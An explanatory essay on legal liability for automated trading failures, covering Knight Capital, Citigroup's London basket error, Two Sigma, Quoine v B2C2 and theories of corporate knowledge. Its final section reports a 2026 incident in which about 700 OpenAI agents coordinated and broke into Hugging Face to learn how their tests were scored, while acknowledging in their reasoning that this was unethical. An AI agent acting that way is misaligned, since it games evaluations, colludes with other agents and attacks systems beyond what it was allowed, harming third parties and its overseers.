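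The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when a Knight system began sending automatic e-mails that mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". By the time the market opened at 9:30, a group of employees had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they came in.

When trading began, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not send that information to the router. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 19,000 per order. Knight's eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

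Knight's staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which let the flag set off Power Peg there too. Senior employees could see shares piling up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to any control that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own, together more than 3,000 times the account's limit.

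Engineers could have read every line of Power Peg, so the router was not one of Matthias's learning machines. The accident still had no obvious culprit, because the decisions behind it were spread over nine years and most looked minor at the time.

### A rule that makes weak controls the offence

The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. Under the rule, brokers that send orders directly to an exchange must control the risks of doing so.

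| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| Automatic limits that block orders once the firm's total exposure passes a set threshold | Position limits for some trading groups, none of which could stop the router |
| Automatic checks that reject erroneous or duplicate orders | Checks on orders before they reached the router, but no comparison of what left it with what had entered it |
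| A written description of the controls | A document that omitted an important trading desk until July 2012 |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | Reviews that never considered whether the router might malfunction |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The legal test is whether the controls were "reasonably designed". This is close to the standard in negligence, but the regulator does not have to prove loss, causation or a guilty mind. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule "willfully", which in American securities law means only that the firm knew what it was doing, whether or not it knew it was breaking a rule. The order describes the technician's mistake in one sentence and names no employee.

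With a similar rule for test cars, Arizona could have fined Uber for its weak oversight of safety drivers before Elaine Herzberg died.

The SEC pointed to a simple check that Knight lacked, a second look at the installation, which would have taken a technician very little time. That weakens the objection that such a rule punishes firms in hindsight, since every accident reveals some check that would have prevented it. Knight's compliance staff had assessed the controls in 2011 and concluded, apparently in good faith, that they were adequate, but the firm had also had a warning. In October 2011 one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out automatic price quotes based on it, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether others could send bad orders for different reasons.

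A more serious weakness is that the rule allows the regulator to act before an accident but does not require it to look for weak controls. Knight's controls had fallen short since July 2011, but the SEC did not act until more than a year after the disaster, in what it described as its first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). If regulators usually learn of weak controls from an accident, a firm that has not yet had one has little reason to fear a fine.

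### What $12 million adds to a loss of $460 million

The penalty was 2.6 per cent of what Knight had already lost. The loss left Knight short of the capital that regulators require, and within days a group of investors put in $400 million in exchange for most of the company. In July 2013 Knight merged with a rival, Getco. When the SEC imposed the penalty that October, it fell largely on people who had not owned Knight on the day of the accident.

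The $12 million fine added almost nothing to Knight's incentive to pay for a second technician, because the accident itself cost the firm $460 million. Nobody at Knight appears to have thought of the risk, and a penalty can change how people handle a risk only if they have it in mind.

The order was probably more useful to Knight's competitors than the fine was. It lists the checks Knight lacked, so other brokers can compare the list with their own checks and can no longer claim not to know what "reasonably designed" meant. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review how it wrote and installed software, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations or an agreed alternative. This review addressed the cause of the accident, as Cruise's software recall did.

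Deterrence is a weak argument for a much larger fine. Most of Knight's $460 million loss went to the traders on the other side of its mistaken orders, so the firm had already paid out more than it probably cost anyone else. The main danger to outsiders was that a broker of its size might collapse with customers' trades unsettled, and a fine big enough to hurt the firm would have made that more likely.

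#### The other traders

In 75 stocks, Knight's orders made up more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of more than 5 per cent. In 37 of those, they made up over half the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent. The SEC observed that some investors got worse prices as a result and others got better ones.

The penalty went to the Treasury, so people who got worse prices received none of it. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent, and the other trades stood. Knight wanted the exchanges to cancel many more. But each cancellation would have returned Knight's money by taking a gain from someone who had dealt with it in good faith, and a rule that let brokers undo their errors would have removed their best reason to avoid making them.

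#### The chief executive's certificate

The market access rule requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply, which is meant to make one person answerable. Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, signed his certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the accident. It stated that Knight had processes in place to comply with the rule, but not that it actually complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error Joyce had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance. It counted the defective certificate as a breach by the company and brought no charge against him. He stayed in his post until the merger.

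Even a correctly worded certificate would have been false, and he would have signed that too. Eight senior employees had already signed similar statements to him, and all of them believed that Knight was complying. The duty to certify works well against an executive who hides a known problem, but much less well when each person signs because someone below has signed, as at Knight, where none of the nine signers had to ask what the router would do if it malfunctioned.

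### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Two regulators supervise large investment firms in Britain. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices behaviour in the markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, tries to ensure that firms are run safely. In May 2024 both fined Citigroup's main London trading company over events on 2 May 2022, a British bank holiday. The account below follows the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

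A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million to offset a client's trade. The tool traders often used to build such baskets was not working, so the trader entered the order by hand. The order screen had one box for the basket's dollar value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the basket came to $444 billion.

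The trader then checked the total in a field that multiplied the number of units by the previous day's index price. The data feed for that price was down, and the software had substituted a price of minus one. The field therefore showed minus 58 million, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, showing 18 at a time. Most were soft blocks, which a trader can override, unlike the hard blocks also on the list. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, should have shown that the basket was far above a $100 million limit. Because of the missing data, it showed only that the software could not find the value. The trader overrode the soft blocks without scrolling through them. A final box showed the remaining value as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

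| Stage | Orders for individual stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading program because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for sale in small pieces over the day | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by the program after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
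| Actually sold before the trader cancelled | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls stopped most of the order, and the program sold slowly, which limited how much of the rest was sold. A leading index of European shares still fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the accident, but the company did not extend it to London until 11 days afterwards. Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 per cent during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

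The people responsible for monitoring also failed to catch the error in time. The team that normally monitored the trading program was on leave, and its stand-in received 284 alerts about oversized orders but didn't pass them on. The stand-in was busy calling around the firm and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A second team used a system that had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the order had been cancelled, got no reply and tried again four hours later. Instead, the trader discovered the mistake after seeing an exposure that made no sense, and cancelled the order after several attempts.

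Both regulators accepted that the trader's slip was the immediate cause, yet they fined the company for its controls. The NTSB had ranked the causes in Tempe the other way round, with the operator first. The regulators' ordering seems better suited to deciding who should pay. Any firm with enough traders will sooner or later employ one who types a number into the wrong box, and only the firm can decide what happens next. (The trader was careless all the same. A box showing $196 billion should have stopped anyone expecting $58 million.)

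### Four years of warnings

Citigroup could hardly claim, as Knight might have, that it had not thought of the risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority set out a long record of warnings:

- In May 2018 the firm sent half of a paired trade to an exchange without the other half, moved the closing price and lost $2.7 million.
- In November 2019 the PRA told the firm that its controls had substantial weaknesses.
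- In August 2020 Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, and that a bad order might disrupt the market. That same month the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.
- In May 2021 a bug caused a router to send about 600 orders a second for a single stock. The exchange noticed before Citigroup did, and the router had produced more than a million orders by the time staff stopped it.
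- In November 2021 and January 2022 the PRA again criticised the firm's trading controls.

The 2021 incident closely resembles Knight's. Engineers had switched off a check that duplicated another one. Because of a bug, this also disabled a separate check against repeated orders, and nobody found out for four months.

Citigroup worked through a long list of repairs and kept the PRA informed, and an outside consultant and its internal auditors confirmed progress. The PRA acknowledged that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the problems its internal reports had identified. But it is easy to work through a long list in the wrong order, and London lacked the block on total value, a control that had existed elsewhere in the company for nine years.

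### How the regulators arrived at £61.6 million

The PRA and the FCA each set a fine in five steps. Annex C of the PRA's notice and the penalty section of the FCA's notice describe these steps in unusual detail.

| Step | PRA | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Profit from the breach | None it could measure | None it could measure |
| 2. Revenue of the relevant business | £242 million, for the European business concerned in 2021 | £480.8 million, for the desks using the order screen since May 2013 |
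| Percentage for seriousness | 25% | 15% |
| Starting figure | £60.5 million | £72.12 million |
| 3. Aggravating and mitigating factors | 20% off, leaving £48.4 million | 45% off, leaving £39.666 million |
| 4. Increase for deterrence | None | None |
| 5. Discount for early settlement | 30% off | 30% off |
| Fine | £33.88 million | £27,766,200 |

The Prudential Regulation Authority puts the combined total of Citigroup's fines at £61.6 million, less than half the sum of the two starting figures. The calculations don't separately include the harm to other investors or the chance of detection, the two terms in Polinsky and Shavell's formula. Revenue is a rough measure of how much damage a business could do, but regulators can look it up.

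The regulators' handling of steps 3 and 4 is open to criticism. Both notices list earlier fines against the firm as aggravating factors, including a £43.9 million penalty on several Citigroup companies in 2019 for poor systems and controls. Each regulator then reduced the fine overall, partly because the other was imposing one, and concluded that deterrence required no increase. It is fair not to fine a company twice for the same failing, but it is less clear why a regulator that had written to the firm about its controls every year, and had already fined it, was confident that less than the starting figure would now be enough.

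#### The discount for settling

Firms get the 30 per cent discount for agreeing a penalty early. It cut the PRA's fine by £14.5 million and the FCA's by £11.9 million. According to the FCA, Citigroup did not dispute the findings, whereas Knight had settled without admitting or denying the findings against it. British settlements therefore leave a clearer public record of what went wrong.

The regulator gains too, because it avoids a contested hearing and can spend the time on other firms. Whether the discount weakens deterrence depends on how the regulator uses that time. A 30 per cent cut in the fine leaves the expected penalty unchanged only if the chance of being fined rises by about 43 per cent. No regulator has shown that its discount has an effect of that size. A regulator could also set a higher starting fine and let the discount bring it back down, but firms that insisted on a hearing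 could then complain that they were paying extra for defending themselves.

#### The German fine

Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, fined a separate Citigroup company in Frankfurt €12,975,000 on 24 May 2024 for the same kind of failing. That company had outsourced the monitoring of its trading programs to Citigroup's London company. Markets Media's *German Regulator Fines Citi for Fat Finger Trades* (2024) reports that BaFin considered the Frankfurt company responsible despite the outsourcing. A hospital likewise keeps its duty to its patients when it outsources their care.

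Banking Dive converts the German fine to $13.9 million. At the exchange rates of the time, the German fine and the two British fines totalled about $92 million. That was about 1 per cent of Citigroup's worldwide profit for 2023, which was $9.2 billion, and equal to about ten hours of the group's revenue.

Citigroup paid almost twice as much in fines as it lost on the trades, whereas Knight's accident cost it 38 times as much as its fine. A large bank can easily absorb a $48 million error, so any pressure on senior executives to make London's controls a priority had to come from the regulators. It is doubtful that $92 million in fines was enough. But the missing block was cheap, and a fine can make a cheap repair worthwhile without threatening a bank's survival, provided it affects whoever decides which repairs come first.

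### Britain's regime for senior managers

British law tries to hold that person directly responsible. After the 2008 banking crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that executives had avoided blame by pointing to collective decisions, and Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. It has applied to banks and the largest investment firms, including Citigroup's London company, since March 2016.

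A firm needs the regulators' approval before it appoints a senior manager. It must give them a written statement of the manager's responsibilities and a map showing how senior managers' responsibilities fit together, with no gaps. Since 2018 the PRA has expected the statements to identify who is responsible for algorithmic trading. A regulator can fine or ban a manager if the firm broke a rule, the manager was responsible for the activity where the breach occurred, and the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably have taken to prevent it.

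The regulator has to prove all of this. Parliament originally put the burden on managers, who would have had to show they had acted reasonably, but dropped that provision before the regime began. Making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is also a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years. That offence would not have covered the events of May 2022, because Citigroup did not fail.

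Both British notices penalise only the company. They do not identify the manager responsible for the trading program or assess what that person did, and neither regulator has announced a sanction against any individual over the accident.

The regime names in advance the manager responsible for gathering knowledge that might otherwise stay scattered, as it did in the Uber case, but whether that manager is at fault is a separate question. A manager at Citigroup could have argued that the repair programme, the consultant's report and the improving audit results were reasonable steps, even though they had not reached the right control in time. The job may also have changed hands during the four years covered by the PRA's notice, in which case each holder would answer only for part of the delay.

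British regulators have shown that they can penalize individual managers for such failures. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million, and in 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the supplier was ready. He had relied on the supplier's assurances without examining them closely enough. His fine was less than a five-hundredth of the bank's, but he had to pay it himself and was publicly named. Such cases remain rare, so a senior manager deciding how urgently to fix a control can still expect that the company, if anyone, will pay.

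### Two Sigma: a firm and an employee

In January 2025 the American hedge fund manager Two Sigma settled charges that it had failed to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in the computer models it uses to choose trades for clients (SEC, 2025). Employees had noticed the weaknesses four years before the firm addressed them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two Sigma Waited Four Years to Fix Known Flaw, SEC Alleges* (2025). Without admitting or denying the findings, Two Sigma paid $90 million in penalties. It also repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts.

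That September the SEC sued the person it says exploited the weakness. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, who built models for Two Sigma, secretly altered at least 14 of them between November 2021 and August 2023. The firm paid him for models that produced new forecasts. The alterations allegedly made his models copy the firm's existing forecasts while appearing original, and earned him millions of dollars in extra pay. They also caused the firm to trade in ways it had not intended.

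Prosecutors brought criminal charges the same day. Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025) lists one count each of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, with a maximum of 20 years in prison for each. Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive at the time, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Unlike Knight and Citigroup, Two Sigma could blame an alleged wrongdoer, but it still paid a penalty. The SEC could settle with the company eight months before it sued Wu because the case against the company depended on its weak controls, not on proving Wu's intent. The case against Wu requires proof of deception.

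Two Sigma's clients also did much better than the investors who had traded at distorted prices in 2012 and 2022. The firm managed the clients' money and owed them a duty of loyalty and care, so it was clear who had lost money and who should repay it. If the $165 million measures the harm correctly, the firm's total payment of $255 million is about what Polinsky and Shavell would recommend for a failing that is detected two times in three. But a flaw that employees knew about for four years, in models that outsiders never see, may well have had more than a one-in-three chance of staying hidden. Part of the other $90 million was for breaking the rule that protects whistleblowers.

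## Quoine v B2C2: whose knowledge counts when programs trade with each other

The SEC could penalise Two Sigma for weak controls without proving what anyone intended, but some private disputes depend on what one side knew. One such dispute began on the night of 19 April 2017, when a program belonging to B2C2, a British trading firm, sold ether for bitcoin on a Singapore cryptocurrency exchange at about 250 times the market price. Quoine, which ran the exchange, reversed the sales the next day, and B2C2 sued. Courts can undo a contract that one side made by mistake if the other side knew of the mistake, but in this case nobody on either side knew about the sales until they were over.

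### The fallback price

The Singapore International Commercial Court's trial judgment, *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), traces the problem to 13 April, when Quoine changed the passwords on several systems but forgot to update its pricing program. That program fetched prices from other exchanges and used them to place Quoine's offers to buy and sell. It stopped working, and Quoine did not notice because the program's warning messages were off. Quoine made about 98 per cent of the trades by market makers, who continually offer both to buy and to sell. Over the next six days, customers used up its old offers, and few new ones replaced them.

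Two customers, the firm Pulsar and Mr Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. Quoine's software constantly used the offers on the exchange to estimate what it would cost them to buy that ether back. Because so few offers were left, the estimate jumped, and the software treated both customers as unable to repay. It began automatically buying ether for them at the best price available. For Pulsar, it started at 0.039 bitcoin per ether, exhausted Quoine's last offers at 0.042, and then took other traders' offers up to 1 bitcoin, which left B2C2's offers, at about 10 bitcoin, as the next best.

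Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had written almost all of its trading program, which normally calculated a price from the 20 best offers on the exchange. The program would have crashed without any offers, so he gave it artificial fallback prices of 10 bitcoin for selling an ether and 0.00001 bitcoin for buying one. The selling price had once been close to infinity, but he cut it to 50 bitcoin and then, in June 2016, to 10, partly so that the exchange would not reject it. He wanted a price that B2C2 "would not regret" if someone accepted it. The program limited how much ether it could sell in one order, but not how much bitcoin it could receive in return.

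An early ruling in the case, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), records an ordinary sale that B2C2 made that night, 23 minutes before its program began offering ether at the fallback price. The table shows what the same quantity would have earned at the fallback price, with bitcoin valued at $1,200, roughly its price at the time.

| | Ether sold | Bitcoin per ether | Bitcoin received | Value |
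|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sale at 23:29 | 46.84 | 0.0397 | 1.86 | $2,200 |
| The same quantity at the fallback price | 46.84 | 10 | 468.4 | $562,000 |
| All the disputed sales, at the usual rate | 309.25 | 0.04 | 12.4 | $14,800 |
| All the disputed sales, as they happened | 309.25 | About 10 | 3,092.5 | $3.7 million |

Pulsar's account held 13.5 bitcoin, which would have paid for all 309 ether at the usual rate. Quoine's software took more than 3,000 bitcoin from the account, leaving a negative balance, because it never checked whether a customer could pay. Quoine's chief technology officer admitted at trial that this was poor design.

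At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine reversed the trades that day, although its terms described a filled order as irreversible.

### Looking for knowledge in the programmer's mind

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, a mistake by one side only. Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side did not know but should have, a court may set the contract aside, provided that side also behaved unconscionably. In the leading Singapore case, decided in 2005, a website listed S$3,854 laser printers at S$66. Six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them, and the court found that they had known the price was wrong.

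Nobody at B2C2 was awake when its program made the trades. According to a criticism of the trial ruling on Oxford Law Blogs (2019), a trader who leaves everything to a program never knows of a mistake at the moment of contracting, however obvious it is, so the usual rule would never apply to such a trader.

Quoine suggested two ways to decide whose knowledge counted. According to SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019), one was to treat the programs as their owners' legal agents. The other was to imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor just before the sale and ask what each would have known. The trial judge rejected both. He saw the programs as machines with no more knowledge than a kitchen blender, and he thought the imaginary meeting was artificial because the parties had chosen to trade without meeting.

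In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges agreed with the trial judge. Both sides' programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the majority considered what the person who had determined that output knew. It asked whether Boonen, when he wrote the fallback price, knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such a mistake. Anything he learned later, up to the time of the trade, also counted. Otherwise, a programmer could discover that other people were trading by mistake, leave the program running and keep the money.

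B2C2 won on this test. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect the firm in conditions he couldn't predict. He had thought it unlikely that anyone would accept it, had not considered forced purchases and did not know that Quoine's pricing program had failed. The majority also doubted that there was a relevant mistake. The price was exactly what the two sides' programs were supposed to produce, and the customers had been wrong only in assuming that the exchange would work properly.

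Courts can apply the majority's rule to evidence that usually exists, since code has dated versions and its author can explain it under cross-examination. But a programmer can escape the rule too easily. The rule applies if he believed that *only* mistaken buyers would accept his price, so it would not cover someone who expected 99 out of 100 of them to be mistaken. Elsewhere the majority used looser wording, asking whether the programmer should have realised that a mistake *might* happen and had designed the program to exploit it. Under either wording, the rule favours a programmer who gives little thought to when the fallback price will apply. A court might find that he should have known, but it would also have to find that he behaved unconscionably, which is hard to prove about someone who gave the matter no thought.

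### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and the state of the market. The answer was already in B2C2's email. Boonen testified that he had checked for errors on the exchange and in his own system, found none, and then thought something incredible must have happened in the market. Mance thought Boonen could not have believed this for more than a second, because B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges.

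Mance's strongest argument is that the majority's rule leaves out the evidence that normally decides such cases. If a seller quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, the buyer recognises the slip because he knows what the goods are selling for that day, and what he believed ten months earlier is irrelevant. In B2C2's case, the majority gave more weight to Boonen's thinking in June 2016 than to the market on 19 April 2017. Mance called computers "outworkers, not overlords", but on the majority's approach people lose an old protection against absurd bargains simply because they use them.

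He also thought that undoing the trades would deprive B2C2 only of a windfall. He would have made the contracts voidable rather than void, so that a court could leave them in place if the bitcoin had already passed to an innocent buyer. Quoine's carelessness didn't settle the matter for him, because the same thing could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable. He also wasn't persuaded by the fact that the parties could have agreed a term about such errors, since that is true of most mistakes for which the law already gives relief. A commentator in the Law Gazette regretted that he was the only dissenter.

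Mance seems right about the fairness of these trades, because nobody could mistake 250 times the market price for a genuine price. At three times the market price, a judge would find it much harder to say what every reasonable trader would have thought. Traders also need to know quickly whether a sale will stand. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already used nine other exchanges to sell nearly a third of the bitcoin it received, although B2C2 did not rely on this in court. An exchange can avoid much of the argument by announcing in advance how far a price must move before the exchange will cancel trades.

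### Why Quoine had to pay

Four weeks before the accident, Quoine posted a risk statement on its website saying that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". Both courts held that the statement was not part of Quoine's contract with B2C2, because users had not received enough notice of it and the terms they had accepted contradicted it. Quoine therefore broke the contract when it took back the bitcoin.

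The loss sensibly fell on Quoine rather than on the two customers whose trades it had reversed. Quoine forgot the password change, had no warnings in place, omitted a basic check on balances and wrote confusing terms, and it could have corrected any of these cheaply. The amount it had to pay is harder to defend, because B2C2 lost only an accidental gain that it had held for less than a day.

The trial judge refused to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin because its price had risen so much since 2017 that this would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. B2C2 had to claim damages instead. In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), a further ruling by the Singapore International Commercial Court that September, he ordered Quoine to pay $4 million into court while its appeal was pending, a sum based on prices on the day of the reversal. Quoine could not afford this alone, but its directors and Japanese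 parent company promised to support it. The $4 million was not a final award, and the judge postponed deciding whether to apply a term that limited Quoine's liability to whatever a user had paid for its services.

Later courts have mostly cited the case on a separate question, whether an exchange holds its customers' cryptocurrency on trust, which would protect the coins from the exchange's creditors. The Court of Appeal found that Quoine had not intended to create a trust. About six weeks later, in *Ruscoe v Cryptopia*, the New Zealand High Court distinguished that finding and held that a hacked exchange did hold its customers' coins on trust. In *ByBit Fintech v Ho Kai Xin* (2023), the Singapore High Court accepted that cryptocurrency can be trust property, a point the Court of Appeal had left open.

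*Durber v PPB Entertainment* (2025), an English gambling case, is closer to the dispute about mistake. A slots game showed a player a jackpot of about £1.1 million because of a human error in setting up the software. The bookmaker, Paddy Power, said she had won only about £20,000. The High Court awarded her the jackpot on the basis of the game's rules and the company's terms, and its decision did not depend on what a programmer had known.

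### A program that goes on learning

In a hypothetical variation of the case, B2C2's program learns to set prices by trial and error, and its programmer stops working on it in January. By April the program has learned to raise its price whenever Quoine's offers disappear, because forced buyers will then pay almost anything. It now profits from other people's breakdowns, as software designed to do so would. The programmer never had this in mind and nobody at the firm has examined the program since January, so the sales would probably stand under the majority's rule.

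A court could reply that the programmer should have known that a program rewarded for profit would find such opportunities. But a programmer could foresee this of almost any trading program that learns, just as some accident is foreseeable with almost any robot that learns among pedestrians. The court could also ask what the firm discovered while the program ran, but this would leave a firm that studied its program's behaviour worse off than one that ignored it. Singapore law treats wilful blindness as actual knowledge, but that rule applies only if somebody suspected a problem and chose not to look.

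Another question is which programmer counts. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it was natural to treat his knowledge as the firm's. But if B2C2 had bought its program from a supplier, it is not obvious why the thoughts of an engineer at another company should decide whether B2C2 could keep the bitcoin.

The majority tied its reasoning to deterministic programs, and the trial judge expected the law to develop differently for AI that might be said to have a mind of its own. Mance's test would work better for a learning program because it does not depend on who wrote the program or when. However, the test is suitable partly because the consequence is mild, since a firm that would have recognised the error can reasonably be made to return a windfall. It would be unreasonable to convict someone of fraud for what he would have known had he been watching. Prosecutors could prove Sarao's intent because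 he had chosen what his program was for.

### Treating the program as part of the company's mind

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis proposes a different way to attribute knowledge in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020). He borrows from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who in 1998 described Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When Otto looks up a museum's address, they argue, the notebook does the job of memory and is part of his mind. Diamantis argues that companies use algorithms in a similar way, so the law should sometimes treat a company as knowing what is on its servers and intending what its automated systems decide.

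Under Diamantis's proposal, the law would treat B2C2 in the variation above as knowing, at the moment of the trade, whatever its program had learned. The firm could no longer avoid that knowledge by leaving the program alone. The proposal would also remove an advantage that companies gain by replacing employees with software, since the law already attributes employees' knowledge to the company.

It is much less clear whether a program's learned settings count as knowledge. They might link disappearing offers with high profits without containing anything like the belief that a buyer is mistaken, and opposing experts could describe the same numbers as knowledge or as a statistical pattern. The proposal could also attribute too much knowledge to a company. If Knight Capital "knew" everything in the automatic emails its staff left unread, a careless firm would look more like one that had deliberately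 let a disaster happen. And when thousands of companies rent the same AI model, it is hard to say whose knowledge its settings would count as.

In *Algorithms Acting Badly* (2021), Diamantis would instead hold a company responsible for an algorithm that it controls and seeks to profit from. This test is easier to apply, but it makes the company responsible without showing that it had a guilty mind.

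A court can often avoid the problem by asking whether the defendant took reasonable care instead of what the defendant knew. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. This approach works for careless statements but not for offences that require intent.

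### Punishing the AI itself

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch examine whether criminal law could convict an AI system directly. They consider cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human behind it is guilty. One example is a Swiss art project, a program that bought random items on an online black market, including ecstasy pills. The police seized the program and the pills but prosecuted nobody.

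Abbott and Sarch argue that a machine could be convicted without having a guilty mind, because the law already convicts companies, which have no minds of their own in the ordinary sense, and some offences require no guilty mind. Convicting an AI system could express condemnation of what happened to the victim. The threat of losing a valuable system might also make developers and owners more careful.

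They nevertheless reject the idea because it would require large legal changes, probably including some form of legal personality for AI, and its benefits would be uncertain. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law for people, such as new offences of carelessness in developing or using AI, together with wider civil liability.

Their conclusion is more convincing than their case for punishment. If the purpose is to make owners careful, a court can fine them directly. Deleting a program hardly hurts a company that can train another one, and a conviction might even help the company by shifting public blame to the program. Their alternative, a new offence of carelessness, would not cover the hardest cases, in which everyone involved has taken reasonable care.

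### Tyndaris v VWM: what the client was promised

Investors who lose money through an AI system may not need to prove what the system or its programmer knew or intended if someone misdescribed the system when selling it. Tyndaris, an investment manager, had a dispute of this kind with VWM, the company of the Hong Kong investor Samathur Li. In 2017 Raffaele Costa of Tyndaris offered Li an investment strategy run by a system called K1, which scanned news and social media to judge investors' mood, predicted the movement of American share futures and sent orders to a broker. Costa showed Li simulations with double-digit returns. According to Bloomberg's 2019 account, Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, $250 million of it his own money and the rest borrowed.

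K1 began trading late that year and regularly lost money, including more than $20 million on one day in February 2018. Li stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued VWM in London for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM countersued for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do. The worst loss came from a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically if the price falls to a set level. Li's lawyers argued that a system as sophisticated as the one Costa had described would not have triggered the order. Tyndaris denied overselling K1 and said it had never guaranteed a profit.

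This made the case much more conventional than Quoine's. The court would have had to decide what Costa said, whether it was true and whether Li relied on it, which are questions about two people and their documents. K1's complexity would still have mattered, because it is hard to judge whether a description of a learning system is accurate when the system's behaviour keeps changing. A losing trade does not prove the description false, and a client who accepts a risky strategy normally bears its losses. The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided whether Tyndaris had promised more than K1 could do.

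## The Hugging Face break-in of 2026: harm done by a company's AI agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a task with little human direction. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack and had told them to attack practice targets, which did not include Hugging Face. The Singapore judges could ask Boonen, who wrote B2C2's program, what it was for, but nobody could give similar evidence about the break-in.

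### Seven hundred agents and no human order

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, sent two people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation, but it provided about $400,000 of free computing and could remove non-public information from the report.

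OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a figure OpenAI accepts, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, but they looked for a way to pass anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in because it would help the group.

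The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The agents accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face's main loss was probably the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems.

A person who knowingly did the same thing would have committed a crime, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out. If that person had been an OpenAI employee doing his job, the company might have been guilty too. With agents, the parts of a guilty mind come apart. OpenAI's engineers intended hacking, but only of practice targets. The decision to attack Hugging Face appears only in the agents' reasoning, and because an agent is not a person in law, that reasoning is nobody's intent. (Under Diamantis's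 proposal, a court could attribute it to OpenAI, and the case would be much simpler.)

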